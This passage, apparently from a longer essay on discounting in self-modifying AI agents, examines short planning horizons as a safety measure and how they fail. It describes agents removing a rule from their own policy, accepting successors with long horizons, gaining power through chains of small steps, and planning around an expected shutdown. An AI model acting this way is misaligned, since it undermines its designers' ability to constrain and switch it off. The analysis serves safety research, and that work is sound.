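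Some philosophers argue that discounting within a single life is justified because less of the present person survives into the distant future. An agent that applied this idea to its successors would give their utility less weight the more it rewrote itself. If it counted a successor's utility at 80%, the upgrade from 0.5 to 0.6 would look like a fall to 0.48, even if the upgrade took no time. This kind of discounting would also violate modification-independence.

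Another defence is that equal weights demand too much of the present. Ramsey calculated, with illustrative figures, that a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300. Greaves cites Kenneth Arrow's calculation that people would have to save more than two-thirds of their income. Some economists reply that the calculations should assume faster technical progress, or should assume that extra consumption does less for people who are already rich. Either change reduces the saving required.

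A self-improving agent can face the same demand in a more extreme form. Suppose it can use each step either to produce utility or to raise its future yield by 1%. It starts with a yield of 0.0001 units per step and has 1,000 steps. If it weights all steps equally, it should invest for the first 899 steps and produce for the last 101, for a total of about 77 units, compared with 0.1 if it never invested. With γ = 0.99 and no deadline, it should never invest, because the 1% gain doesn't quite make up for a one-step delay. But under the undiscounted plan, anyone who depends on the agent during the first 899 steps gets nothing.

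Critics of the argument from sacrifice say it confuses what is valuable with what morality requires. We can hold that future utility matters equally and still deny that people must give up most of their income for it. A designer could likewise keep equal weights and require the agent to produce some minimum at every step. But the requirement has to be part of the utility function. If it is only a rule in the present policy, a successor without it would earn a higher total, so the agent would have a reason to remove the rule.

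Greaves separately discusses a political defence of discounting. People discount their own future, and a government might have to respect its citizens' preferences. The designer of an agent that acts for particular users could use the same argument to justify matching those users' discount rates. But those rates may be hyperbolic, in which case the agent would again have a motive to rewrite itself.

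### Short horizons on purpose

Some AI safety writers have proposed deliberately giving an agent a very short horizon, at least while its designers are testing it. If the weight of utility halves every second, the agent will prefer a reward 100 seconds away to an immediate one only if the later reward is more than 2^100 (about 10^30) times as large. Such an agent would have little reason to spend months gaining power, even if it expected enormous rewards afterwards.

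Supporters argue that the agent would keep this limit when it rewrites itself, because a successor that planned for the distant future would probably do worse in the near future. A perfect optimiser would keep the limit if it used geometric weights or, until the last step, a fixed deadline. An agent with a moving window would instead want to make later versions optimise for the period its window covers now.

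The argument is much weaker for an imperfect optimiser. With one step per second and γ = 0.5, the highest possible value is 2. If the agent tolerates an error of a thousandth of that, or 0.002, it can accept any successor that takes over from step 11, even one with a horizon of a thousand years, because everything from then on is worth less than 0.002 to the agent. A short horizon removes the agent's motive for long plans, but it also leaves the agent with almost no motive to keep its horizon short.

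Critics of a limited planning horizon have concentrated on what happens after it ends. Yudkowsky describes designers who propose a horizon of a thousand years, and objects that their system would be willing to make the galaxy explode in year 1,001. A shorter horizon makes the agent indifferent to nearer events, so one that cared only about the next second might throw a brick without caring where it landed.

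The limit also fails to exclude long plans that require no immediate sacrifice. If two moves earn the same immediate reward and one also increases the agent's power, even a very impatient agent has a slight reason to choose that one. A series of profitable short-term steps may have the same result as a long-term plan. The investing agent with γ = 0.99 refuses to give up a step for a gain of 1%, but it accepts a gain of 2% and keeps accepting such gains until it approaches the highest possible yield. The protection depends on the agent's power growing more slowly than its discount weights shrink.

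Yudkowsky credits Carl Shulman with a stranger objection. If the discount weights also apply to the past, earlier utility counts for more than utility now, so an agent that discounts at 5% a year has an almost unlimited incentive to look for a way to travel back in time. A higher rate makes the incentive stronger. The models of self-modifying agents avoid this problem by adding up value only from the present step onwards.

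Designers also have to distinguish a limit on how far ahead the agent values outcomes from a plan to switch it off. Suppose an agent values every step equally but is 99% sure that someone will stop it at step 100. It would still give up 1 unit of utility before then for 500 units afterwards, because a 1% chance of 500 units is worth 5. It plans for the unlikely case that it keeps running because most of its expected utility comes from that case. An agent that places no value on anything after step 100 would refuse the trade.

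Supporters suggest starting with a very short horizon and lengthening it as confidence grows, but the agent's behaviour can change abruptly when the horizon passes a threshold. With equal weights, the 50-step upgrade is worthwhile only if the deadline is more than 300 steps away, so an agent tested at 100, 200 and 299 steps would leave its own code alone each time.
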